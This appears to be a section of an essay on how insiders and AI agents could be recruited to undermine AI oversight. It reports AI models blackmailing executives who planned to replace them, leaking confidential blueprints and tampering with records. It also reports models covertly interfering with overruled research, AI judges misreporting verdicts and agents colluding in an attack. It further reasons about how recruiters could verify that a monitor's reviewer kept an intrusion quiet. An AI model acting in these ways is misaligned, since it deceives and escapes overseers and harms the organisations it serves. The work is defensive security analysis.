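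A recruit may therefore have a grievance that nobody can see. Michael Peri, a US Army electronic-warfare specialist, fled to East Germany with a laptop and military secrets, returned within two weeks and pleaded guilty to espionage. According to Band and colleagues, he felt overworked and unappreciated but had been unable to say so. He left the day before he was due to give a presentation for a "Soldier of the Month" award.

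### The base-rate problem

Suppose that an AI company has 2,000 staff and that two of them are recruits. It has an indicator that flags 80% of recruits and 5% of everyone else, which would be very good by the standards of this field. On average, the indicator will flag 1.6 recruits and 99.9 other people, so about one in 63 of the people flagged will be a recruit.

The indicator is 16 times as likely to flag a recruit as an innocent employee, but innocent employees outnumber recruits by 999 to one, so most of the people it flags are innocent. This is easy to miss in case studies, which give the share of known insiders who showed a sign. An employer needs to know what share of the people who show the sign are insiders.

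Grievance would be a much worse indicator because it is so common. If 85% of recruits had a grievance, the same share as among the saboteurs, and 30% of other staff had one too, the company would have a list of 601 people, of whom 1.7 on average would be recruits. Recruits would make up 0.3% of the list, compared with 0.1% of the whole workforce. People with a grievance would be more likely to be recruits, but no company could sensibly investigate 600 people on that basis.

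Combining signs helps, which is the best argument for a model like Shaw and Sellers's. If the company acted only when two independent signs appeared, each as accurate as the original indicator, it would flag about 1.3 recruits and 5 other people, so one in five of those flagged would be a recruit. But it would miss 36% of recruits instead of 20%. The signs are also seldom independent. Someone going through a divorce may argue with colleagues, arrive late and fall into debt all at once, so the second and third signs add less information than independent signs would.

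False alarms can also turn innocent employees into threats. Shaw and Sellers warn that an overly aggressive investigation can push a person towards harm, and Moore's *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* makes a similar point about relying too heavily on measures that try to force employees to behave. If clumsy questioning turned two of the 100 innocent people into willing recruits, the company would gain as many as it had to begin with.

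The same indicator is far more useful once other evidence has narrowed the field. Suppose someone has deleted a serious alert and exactly one of ten reviewers must have done it. The indicator would flag the culprit with a probability of 0.8, along with an average of 0.45 of the nine innocent reviewers. Across many such cases, about 64% of the people it flagged would be guilty. A company would therefore do better to start from the missing alert than from a list of unhappy staff.

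### Grievances in AI oversight

Disagreement is part of an overseer's job. A safety researcher reports a problem, and someone else decides whether to release the model anyway. A researcher who loses that argument may feel wronged for reasons unrelated to pay or promotion. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems smarter than people, resigned in protest in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon took a job at Anthropic, a rival company.

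Overruling an employee can end worse when nobody addresses their complaint. Band and colleagues describe a database administrator at a US government agency whose colleagues kept overriding her technical decisions. She complained to human resources, which took no action, and her supervisor later demoted her. She then filed a discrimination complaint and took a job elsewhere. When she learned that the complaint had failed, she logged in remotely and deleted critical data, which took 115 employees 1,800 hours to restore. Band and colleagues use the case to illustrate predispositions, because she had earlier developed depression. The agency's handling of her complaints seems to explain her actions at least as well.

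When a respected colleague leaves over safety concerns, those who stay may take it as proof that objections don't work, and they may also have to take on that person's work. A small review team also loses someone who might have noticed a colleague behaving oddly.

In 2026 many AI employees were arguing about how quickly companies should build more capable systems. On 28 July employees of several leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able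 to Pace*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

The letter was open dissent, though in some respects it barely departed from the company's own position. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work on such tools. A week before the letter appeared, the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and later said that the industry might have to pace development. An employer that treated signing the letter as a warning sign would have had to investigate senior executives for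 holding a view close to Altman's.

In a copy of the petition's list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have feared their employers, while others may have wanted to avoid journalists and strangers. Anonymity on a public petition is poor evidence of disloyalty, and a recruit who wanted to stay unnoticed would have had good reason not to sign at all.

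Staff have also protested openly about military work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The signatories used their position as employees to influence the companies publicly, whereas recruitment depends on the employer not knowing about it.

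Data labellers have less chance to be heard. Many are poorly paid gig workers, and the developer that uses their work may not be their employer. A labeller with a complaint about pay or distressing material may blame the contractor, the developer or both, and the developer may never hear about it. The sabotage study is little help in judging the risk because it included few people like labellers. Of its insiders, 77% were full-time employees and 86% held technical jobs such as system administrator or programmer.

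### Whistleblowers and recruits

Some writing on insider risk puts whistleblowers and spies in the same category. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* reproduces a 2017 typology of insiders and adds, under "malicious", people who evade security measures to "expose perceived malfeasance". Shaw and Sellers apply their model to three cases: Benedict Arnold, the American general who secretly went over to the British in 1780; Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave classified files to WikiLeaks for publication; and Aaron Alexis, who attacked people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. An employer may want to prevent all three kinds of act, but an employee with a safety concern should not have to wonder whether the security office sees them as a potential traitor.

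Audience, secrecy and purpose together distinguish whistleblowers from recruits fairly well. Whistleblowers disclose to someone who can correct the wrong. They may hide their names, but they want that person to examine the disclosure and act on it, whereas a recruit has to hide even the fact that anything has gone wrong.

Purpose is the least reliable of these, because people who spy for another country can sincerely believe they are doing good. What the person disclosed is a more useful guide. An evaluator who gives a regulator the test results that a developer concealed has disclosed roughly what the complaint requires. If the evaluator also hands over the model's weights and a list of colleagues, the purpose was probably something else.

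A recruiter can exploit the overlap by posing as an official or a reporter. An employee who believes they are reporting a danger to a regulator has been tricked rather than recruited.

### Legal protection

American trade-secret law already makes a similar distinction. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity can protect a researcher who gives confidential test results to a prosecutor, but not one who gives them to a rival. However, it requires a suspected violation, and a developer can make a dangerous decision without breaking any law.

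California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

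The Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Many overseers fit that description, but contractors' data labellers and outside evaluators appear not to. The Act's protections also do not cover disclosures to the press. Other California law gives broader protection to employees who report suspected illegality to the authorities.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors and former staff as well as employees, and by protecting reports of substantial dangers even when nobody has broken a law. In the European Union, the AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former workers, and it protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when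 the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

### Safe channels and leaks

People who favour these protections sometimes argue that the protections also reduce recruitment. An employee with a safe channel for objections has less need of a sympathetic outsider, and a recruiter can't as easily claim that nobody inside will listen. Employees who trust the channel may also use it to report a suspicious approach, which makes the whole workforce a worse target. The Carnegie Mellon survey fits this argument, but it measured whether staff felt supported, not whether they had a safe channel or refused a recruiter.

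The database administrator's case shows how a complaint channel can fail. She used two official procedures before she attacked. One led to no action and the other to a rejection. An employer can't uphold every complaint, but it can investigate promptly and give reasons. It can also remove a person's remote access when they leave, whatever the outcome of the complaint.

Protected channels could also make leaks easier. Each report brings sensitive information to more people, and someone who has disclosed one secret for a good reason may find it easier to disclose another. These risks differ greatly between channels. An internal channel adds a few readers who already work for the company. A public authority adds people outside the company. They can be required to keep the report confidential, but they may become targets for recruitment because they hold accounts of a model's unfixed weaknesses.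 Publication makes the information available to everyone.

Leaks also happen where no safe channel exists, so the right comparison is with what the same employees would do without one. Some would stay silent, some would resign, and a few would go to a reporter or anyone else who seemed willing to listen. Sending some of that last group to a regulator would probably reduce uncontrolled disclosure. The argument for safe channels is stronger than the argument against them, though it relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Companies would have good reason to provide these channels even if they never prevented a recruitment, because some of the employees' objections will be right.

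## How recruiter and recruit verify each other

Recruiters and recruits can't check references or rely on a contract the way a company can when it hires someone, because neither side can safely ask anyone about the other and no court will enforce an agreement to betray an employer. Each also has good reason to fear the other, since the insider may be working with security officers and the recruiter may be a security officer.

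| Who is checking | Question | What helps to answer it | Why the answer may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Is the insider genuine? | Information too damaging to give away as bait | A genuine volunteer may start with a modest sample |
| Recruiter | Does the insider have the access they claim? | Samples that experts can compare with what they already know | The insider may since have lost that access |
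| Recruiter | Will the insider perform? | A delivery | Some services leave nothing to inspect |
| Insider | Who is really asking? | Something that only the supposed recruiter could do | The supposed recruiter may be helping someone else |
| Insider | Is this a sting? | A payment larger than investigators would risk | Investigators may pay it |
| Insider | Will the recruiter keep the promise? | Payment in instalments | Protection and most of the money may come much later |

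In a false-flag approach, the recruiter pretends to represent someone else. The defending side uses this method in stings, and hostile states can use it on people who would refuse to help them knowingly. An overseer who would never work for a foreign government might help a campaign to make AI models public and have no way of finding out who runs it.

### Adolf Tolkachev

In January 1977, Adolf Tolkachev, an electronics engineer at a Soviet military research institute, asked a driver at a Moscow petrol station in English whether he was American, then left a folded note on the car seat. The driver happened to be the CIA's chief in the city. The note proposed a confidential meeting with an American official but did not give Tolkachev's name. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) tells his story from CIA files.

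CIA headquarters decided not to reply. The KGB often used "dangles", people who pretended to volunteer so it could identify CIA officers, expel them and learn how they worked. Nothing in the note showed that the writer knew any secrets. The next secretary of state was also due to visit Moscow, and the new Carter administration didn't want an incident.

Tolkachev came back twice in February. In his third note he wrote that he understood why the Americans feared a provocation, and that he had left out details because he worried about how they would handle his letters. The Moscow chief was impressed and asked for permission to respond, but headquarters refused. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him.

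In December he gave a letter to someone who had got out of a car with American plates. It included two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Gardner Hathaway, the new Moscow chief, wanted to answer. Analysts found the pages very interesting but unlikely to do the Soviet Union "grave damage", apparently the standard headquarters had set for risking a meeting. Headquarters refused again in January 1978, a week after the Soviet Union had expelled an American official.

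The grave-damage standard limited the CIA's risk to cases that were worth it, and it was also a sensible test for a dangle. The KGB could give away harmless documents without losing much, so these documents proved little about the person who delivered them.

In February the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics. That month Tolkachev handed Hathaway another note, describing a "vicious circle": he was afraid to write much about himself, and the CIA was afraid to contact him without those details. He gave all but two digits of his phone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood showing the missing digits. Hathaway's wife drove past and wrote them down. Headquarters now agreed to contact him, but Tolkachev's wife answered the first two calls. On 1 March Tolkachev delivered 11 more pages, including his name, address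 and employer, and said he would give up if this attempt failed.

He ended the deadlock by taking most of the risk himself. If the KGB had obtained that last letter, it would have needed little other evidence against him.

A CIA officer phoned Tolkachev on 5 March, using a name Tolkachev had suggested, which showed that the caller had read his note. Headquarters still wanted more proof, and the two sides did not meet until New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after the petrol station. In March 1979 a senior American military official reported that Tolkachev's information fully matched existing intelligence from photographs and intercepted communications. It also included details of new weapons that the United States might not otherwise have learned for years.

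Tolkachev couldn't check the CIA's promises as thoroughly. In 1980 it agreed to pay him as much as the American president earned, and more in later years, but it held most of the money in an account for him to use if he left the Soviet Union. He asked to receive the interest in roubles every year, which gave him some evidence that the account was real. The account held more than a million dollars by the end of 1983, but he never left the Soviet Union to use it.

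Tolkachev also couldn't check whether the CIA could keep his name secret. In 1983 the agency dismissed Edward Lee Howard, an officer it had been preparing to handle the case. Royden has little doubt that Howard later betrayed Tolkachev to the KGB. Aldrich Ames also gave the KGB his name. On 13 June 1985 CIA officers saw Tolkachev's usual signal that he was ready to meet, and the KGB seized the American who went. The signal had been reliable for years, but the officers couldn't tell from it whether he was still free. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

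For a defender, the beginning of the story is the most striking part, because the KGB's dangles delayed one of the CIA's best sources by more than a year when the KGB did not know he existed. They did not stop him, but a less stubborn volunteer would probably have given up.

### Jonathan Toebbe

By contrast, Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, had an eager buyer but suspected a trap himself. In April 2020 he mailed a package of Navy documents to a foreign government, with a letter asking it to pass them to its military intelligence agency. Prosecutors did not name the country, but unnamed officials identified it as Brazil in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. Brazilian officials gave the letter to the FBI, and that December an undercover agent began writing to Toebbe, posing as a Brazilian representative.

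*Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), the FBI affidavit in the case, quotes the emails at length. Toebbe refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in cryptocurrency, which he thought would show that he was not dealing with "an unwelcome third party". The agent offered $10,000 and wanted him to leave a sample at a place the agent would choose. Toebbe objected that an adversary who had intercepted his first message would want the same arrangement, because an amateur would be unlikely to notice surveillance there.

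As a test, Toebbe then suggested that the buyer display a signal on its building over the Memorial Day weekend, when he could be in Washington. The FBI arranged for a signal in the window of a Brazilian government building, which it could only have done with Brazilian help, according to the Times report. On 31 May 2021 Toebbe confirmed that he had received the signal. He wrote that he now felt comfortable enough to reveal that he lived near Baltimore. Four weeks later, FBI agents watched him leave a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at a place they had chosen.

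The signal was good evidence that the FBI had not intercepted the letter without Brazil's knowledge, but very poor evidence that Brazil had not handed it over, because a government that had done so would probably also help with the signal. Suppose Toebbe had thought there was a 10% chance of interception, a 20% chance that Brazil had handed the letter over and a 70% chance that the buyer was genuine. The signal would rule out interception, so the chance of a sting would fall from 30% to 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. Toebbe behaved as if it had fallen almost to zero.

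He made a similar mistake about money. In a letter he left at a second drop in July, he argued that American investigators might risk $10,000 or $20,000 as bait but would never deliver $100,000. He told the buyer that the payments so far fit an attempt to entrap him. In the same letter he offered to sell the rest of the documents in instalments totalling $5 million. At the end of August the FBI paid him $70,000, bringing the total to $100,000.

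The FBI was also checking Toebbe. A Navy expert confirmed that his samples contained restricted information about submarine reactors, and the drops let agents see who was delivering them. On 9 October, the FBI arrested him and his wife Diana, who had apparently acted as a lookout.

The couple also misjudged the penalty, at least when they made their first plea deals. Jonathan's deal would have put him in prison for 12.5 to 17.5 years, but the judge rejected it, according to USNI News' *Judge Rejects Plea Deal for Submarine Spy Couple* (2022). Diana faced up to three years under hers. After new guilty pleas, he was sentenced to 232 months and she to 262, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

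Both Toebbe and Tolkachev cared who the buyer was. Toebbe seems to have thought it would be immoral to sell to Russia or China, and Tolkachev wrote that he would not have contacted the Chinese embassy for any sum. A Chinese officer posing as a Brazilian or an American might have had a better chance of recruiting them than one who told the truth.

### The recruit's choice

Toebbe and Tolkachev were volunteers, but someone who receives an approach faces the same uncertainty. Let *q* be the chance that the approach is a sting, *k* the chance that a genuine recruiter pays, *B* the benefit to the insider, *d* the chance that someone later discovers a genuine deal, and *P* the penalty. Assume that a sting always ends in punishment without any reward, and that refusing leaves the insider no better or worse off. An insider who cares only about average results should accept if

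(1 − *q*)*kB* > [*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*]*P*.

The left side is the insider's expected reward, which depends on the recruiter being genuine and paying. The right side is the expected penalty from a sting or later discovery.

Suppose *B* = 1, *k* = 0.6, *d* = 0.1 and *P* = 3. If the chance of a sting is 5%, the expected reward is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the expected penalty is (0.05 + 0.095) × 3 = 0.435, so the insider gains on average by accepting. At 15%, the reward falls to 0.51 and the penalty rises to 0.705, so the insider loses on average. The insider breaks even when the chance of a sting is about 9%.

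Doubts about payment can deter an insider as effectively as doubts about identity. If *k* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, accepting is never worthwhile in this example, even if the insider is certain there is no sting. Doubling the benefit while *k* stays at 0.6 raises the break-even chance of a sting from 9% to 23%.

The rule is less useful when the recruiter makes a threat, because the recruit may then be harmed for refusing. At a 15% chance of a sting, accepting means an average loss of 0.195, which is still better than refusing if the recruiter has threatened a harm of 0.5. Fear of stings is therefore least likely to deter coerced employees, who need someone they can safely tell about the threat.

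The insider also acts on a personal estimate of *q*, which may be badly wrong, as Toebbe's was. *B* does not have to be money. Tolkachev knew that the KGB might kill him, but he wanted to damage the Soviet system, partly because of what it had done to his wife's parents. A defender can't assume that a risk that would deter a thief will also deter someone like Tolkachev.

### A promise not to notice

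Tolkachev and Toebbe both supplied documents that experts could examine. A buyer of stolen model weights can check them even better by running the model. But a recruit who reviews alerts and promises to ignore an intrusion gives the recruiter nothing to examine.

The recruiter can see whether the intrusion went unnoticed, but success may be only weak evidence that the recruit helped. Suppose an automated monitor flags 20% of such intrusions and an honest reviewer misses one flagged case in ten. Without help, an intrusion would go unnoticed 82% of the time: 80% because the monitor didn't flag it, and 2% because the reviewer missed the alert. With a recruit who keeps the promise, it would always go unnoticed. A recruiter who had thought the recruit equally likely to keep the promise or to take the money and do nothing should therefore become only slightly more confident after a success, going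 from 50% to 55%.

If the monitor flags 95% of intrusions, only 14.5% would go unnoticed without the recruit's help, and a success should raise the recruiter's confidence to 87%. Improving a monitor can therefore make the person who reads its alerts more valuable to a recruiter and easier to check. This is a reason to have more than one person read a good monitor's alerts.

A failed intrusion is harder to interpret because the recruit can blame a colleague who happened to see the alert. The recruiter also has to risk the whole operation to test the recruit this way.

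A recruiter who can't confirm that a recruit kept quiet may refuse to pay, which lowers *k*. But silence is also hard for an employer to detect, which lowers *d*. If *d* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the earlier example, the break-even chance of a sting rises from 9% to 16%. If *k* then halves to 0.3, the break-even chance falls to about 8%. So silence might be no more attractive to a potential recruit than selling documents, despite the lower risk of getting caught.

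Recruiters could respond by asking for something easier to check, such as a copy of an alert, a list of what the monitors look for or an evaluator's draft report. This would do extra harm, because the recruiter would get information as well as the recruit's silence. But the recruit would have to open files or send messages, and the employer might notice. A softened finding in a published evaluation can be only partly checked, because the recruiter can read it but can't tell whether the evaluator would have written the same thing anyway.

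A recruiter can't easily check that a recruit has kept silent, which probably protects oversight from a recruiter who wants a single favour from a stranger. It protects much less against an intelligence service that can spend years with a recruit, testing them with requests for documents before asking them to overlook something. A recruiter may also feel little need to check someone who sincerely shares its aims. These conclusions rest on reasoning about incentives, since there are no known cases of recruitment against AI oversight to compare them with.

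### Stings as a defence

An AI developer could hire people to pose as recruiters and see how its staff respond. This might catch someone who is willing to betray the company, and might deter others, because an employee who knows that some offers are fake has to assume a higher *q*.

Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, was doubtful when an interviewer at a conference on controlling AI systems raised the idea of testing employees with stings. He said that stings are expensive and risky, and that investigators need enough evidence about a person before they start one (Kelly 2025, *Control & Computer Security*). Picking an employee at random and trying to buy secrets from them would be "highly unusual", he said. He also mentioned employees' constitutional rights, which AI models do not have, and said he would find such tests distasteful.

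One of his concerns was entrapment, which means inducing someone to do something they were not already disposed to do. In American law, it is a defence to a criminal charge if the government did the inducing. Toebbe could hardly have claimed it, because he had offered the documents before the FBI wrote to him. A private company acting on its own is not bound by the Constitution in the way the FBI is, but if it approached randomly chosen employees, it would be tempting people who have offered nothing and whom it has no reason to suspect.

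Random stings would also be a poor way to find recruits. Suppose a company with 2,000 staff, two of them recruits, tests 50 people a year. On average, it would test 0.05 recruits a year. If one in a hundred of the other staff would accept an offer that nobody else would ever have made them, about 0.5 of those tested each year would fail. The company would catch ten people it had tempted itself for every recruit it tested, and that recruit might recognise the trap and report it.

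The case for deterrence is better. If employees receive one fake offer for every ten genuine ones, *q* is one in eleven, the break-even point in the earlier example. Genuine offers may be rare at any one company, so a few stings could be enough. But stings deter only if staff know about them, and staff who know may start to wonder whether a new friend works for the security department. Resentment about this could make some employees less willing to report a real approach. Others might report more, in case the approach is a test. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

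A company can get some of the benefit without tempting anyone. Kelly says employers send their staff fake phishing emails all the time, and he has never heard of anyone losing their job for falling for one. A developer could send a suspicious message that offers no money and count how many people report it, to learn how risky it would be for a recruiter to approach its staff. The sender should not pose as a regulator or a journalist, because that would give employees with a safety concern reason to distrust real regulators and journalists.

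The US Transportation Security Administration tests its airport screeners by trying to get prohibited items past them. An organization could similarly add cases with known problems to its alert reviewers' queue, which would check whether they do their work but would not involve trying to corrupt them. This would not expose a reviewer who had agreed to ignore only one particular alert, unless a test case happened to resemble it.

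An actual sting makes more sense when there is already evidence against someone, such as a letter offering to sell test results. By then, the police should run it rather than the employer. The FBI's operation against Toebbe took more than nine months from the first email to the arrest, and it needed undercover agents, surveillance teams, $100,000 and the cooperation of a foreign government.

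## AI agents as the ones recruited

AI developers now use AI models to grade other models' answers, monitor their actions and flag cases for human review. A model that does this as an agent is an overseer under the definition used here, and an outsider who wants to suppress an alert might find it easier to influence the model than the staff around it. The model has no debts, parents abroad or career for the outsider to exploit, but the outsider could try to influence it through the text it reads for its work, some of which comes from strangers.

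### Three ways to gain an agent's cooperation

An outsider can deceive an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a document. The agent then carries them out as if they came from someone it works for. An outsider can also give the agent reasons it accepts, or tamper with the model's training to give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a party its users and overseers don't know about.

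| Method | Closest human case | Is it recruitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An employee who obeys a forged memo | No, because the agent does not know it is working against its organisation |
| Reasons the agent accepts | An insider who agrees to help | Yes, if the agent recognises that the organisation would object and hides what it is doing |
| Secret loyalty | A planted employee | No, this is infiltration |

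Whether an outsider has deceived or persuaded an agent depends on how the agent treats the outsider's text, regardless of how the text arrived. A planted document, for example, could contain an argument instead of an order. If the agent recognises that an outsider wrote it and that its organisation would object, but goes along with it anyway, the outsider has persuaded the agent.

Nobody has to recruit an AI agent with a secret loyalty, because it already has that loyalty when the organisation starts to trust it. Martin and Mercer suggest that an outsider might infiltrate an organisation by arranging for it to acquire such a system. If an engineer at the developer secretly tampers with the training on an outsider's behalf, the outsider has recruited the engineer rather than the agent.

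Writers use the term "secret loyalty" in different ways. IAPS distinguishes sophisticated secret loyalties from political bias, which ordinary evaluations can detect fairly easily, and from basic backdoors, which activate on a trigger phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would scheme for the attacker in many situations without a trigger, and IAPS judged that models at the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to do this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) uses the term for an objective that favours a particular actor and activates under a private condition.

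"Knowing" cooperation is harder to define for software. Martin and Mercer argue that a language model's misleading output is not a sign of deceitful intent, because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They describe an experiment in which a model received an inside tip about a share trade, acted on it although the company disapproved of insider trading, and hid its real reasons from its manager. They suggest that it may not be obvious to a model that it should do what management says. That might explain the trade, but it doesn't explain as well why the model hid its reasons.

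A security team can treat an agent's cooperation with an outsider as knowing if the agent distinguishes what the organisation wants from what the outsider wants, conceals the difference, and behaves differently when the reasons for cooperating change. The team does not need to settle whether the model is conscious. The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but not enough by itself, since it may not accurately describe what produced the behaviour.

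### The corporate-espionage experiment

Experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025 provide some of the best evidence that reasons can be enough to recruit an AI agent. The experiments placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies. Each model handled email, had access to sensitive information and could act without a person's approval. The experiments tested for "agentic misalignment", in which a model independently chooses harmful actions to achieve its goals.

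In the espionage scenario, the company was a military contractor with confidential defence blueprints. The model had a goal, such as protecting American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The model could also send secret plans to what The Decoder calls a "supposedly friendly competitor", an outside company that claimed to share the model's goal.

VentureBeat reports that all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, even when nothing threatened their continued operation, and describes several models' willingness to leak as nearly universal. Across the experiments, either a conflict over goals or a threat to replace the model was enough to produce harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models mostly behaved safely.

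The espionage scenario comes close to recruitment because an outside party stood to gain and at least one model, DeepSeek-R1, recognised that it was breaking its company's trust. Its reasoning included the line "Violation of corporate confidentiality justified by higher national security imperative." In the MICE framework, the inducement was ideology. The competitor only had to appear to have the right aims, without paying or threatening anyone, so a competitor that lied about its aims might have received the same documents.

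Threats of replacement had their clearest effect in a different scenario, in which a model had information that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In one variation, models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement had the same objectives. The results suggest that a threat to an agent's continued operation can change its behaviour, but they do not measure cooperation with an outsider because the scenario did not include one.

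The researchers warned against treating the results as a forecast. They had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas an agent in a real company could usually raise the problem or find another solution. The experiments also left out safeguards such as monitoring. The researchers had not seen such behaviour in real deployments, and Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely prevent today's systems from acting this way.

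The espionage result also has a more ordinary explanation. The model's goal came from its instructions, so a model that leaked the blueprints was arguably following one of its employer's instructions at the expense of another. But the researchers also tried explicit rules, including one against disclosing confidential information to outsiders, and these reduced harmful behaviour without ending it. In the blackmail scenario, such rules cut the rate from 96% to 37%. Confusion about what the company wanted can't easily explain the remaining cases.

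### What later models do

Anthropic's newer Claude models do much better on the original test. The company's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. This is only indirect evidence about how they would respond to a friendly competitor.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier misbehaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary conversations rather than tasks in which the model could take actions. They think that in the unfamiliar test the model treated its instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned to expect an AI to behave in such a story.

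Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations similar to the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. They think this smaller set is more likely to help in new situations because it does not resemble the test.

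A good score can also mislead if the model was trained on cases similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in very different situations. So a developer that reports a perfect score should also disclose whether it trained the model on similar cases.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic's later system cards, the reports that accompany its models, describe substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but they found other failures in more than a dozen recent models. In one of their new simulations, a model objected to a research project and the project's leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.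 Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

In another simulation, a company founder wanted help hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The founder was the agent's own user rather than an outside recruiter, but the results suggest that some agents will do serious harm for whoever they take to be in charge.

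Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so the rates cannot be used to rank models by safety. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs of the research simulation.

### When an AI judge rejects the consequences

In another experiment, more directly about oversight, Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges records in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct answer was no. In one version, they told the judge that this answer would help train future models not to refuse in such cases. As the judge in that version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls.

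When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that an honest answer no longer threatened the refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The judges read the same records each time, so the stated consequence must account for much of the difference. Some judges also wrote that they wanted to avoid training future models to obey harmful orders.

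A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, and in most of the remaining calls it gave no usable answer, usually because it declined. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, several Claude judges still gave the wrong answer, at rates from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

Models from other companies had much lower error rates in the original version, between 1.1% and 14.4%. But the records concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which the researchers chose because Claude models often treat them as morally important. Other models might be just as unreliable when judging records on other subjects.

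The judges misreported what they had read for a reason they found convincing. This was not recruitment, because no outsider took part, but a recruiter would need the same behavior from an AI overseer. A false answer misinforms the humans who rely on the judge, even if many people would admire the motive.

### Can agents recruit one another?

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

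Parts of this attack look like recruitment. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and was then apparently persuaded to attempt something that would make it fail its own task.

But no outsider recruited the agents. They all worked for OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the company's test was scored. The attack was therefore closer to a conspiracy among insiders. Abouammo introduced a colleague at Twitter to an outsider, but no agent is known to have done this with the others. If one of the agents had secretly been serving an outsider, its success in persuading the others would have counted as recruitment.

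It is also unclear how much persuasion was necessary. Agents based on the same few models, with similar tasks and the same information, might have joined because each was already disposed to. Investigators could test this by giving comparable agents the same information with and without encouragement from others. If both groups joined equally often, encouragement would not be the cause.

### How agents differ as targets

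AI agents often have broad access because, as Martin and Mercer point out, organisations use them to process more information than people can. They are also easy to contact if their work involves reading material from outside, because an outsider can then reach them without first identifying or meeting them.

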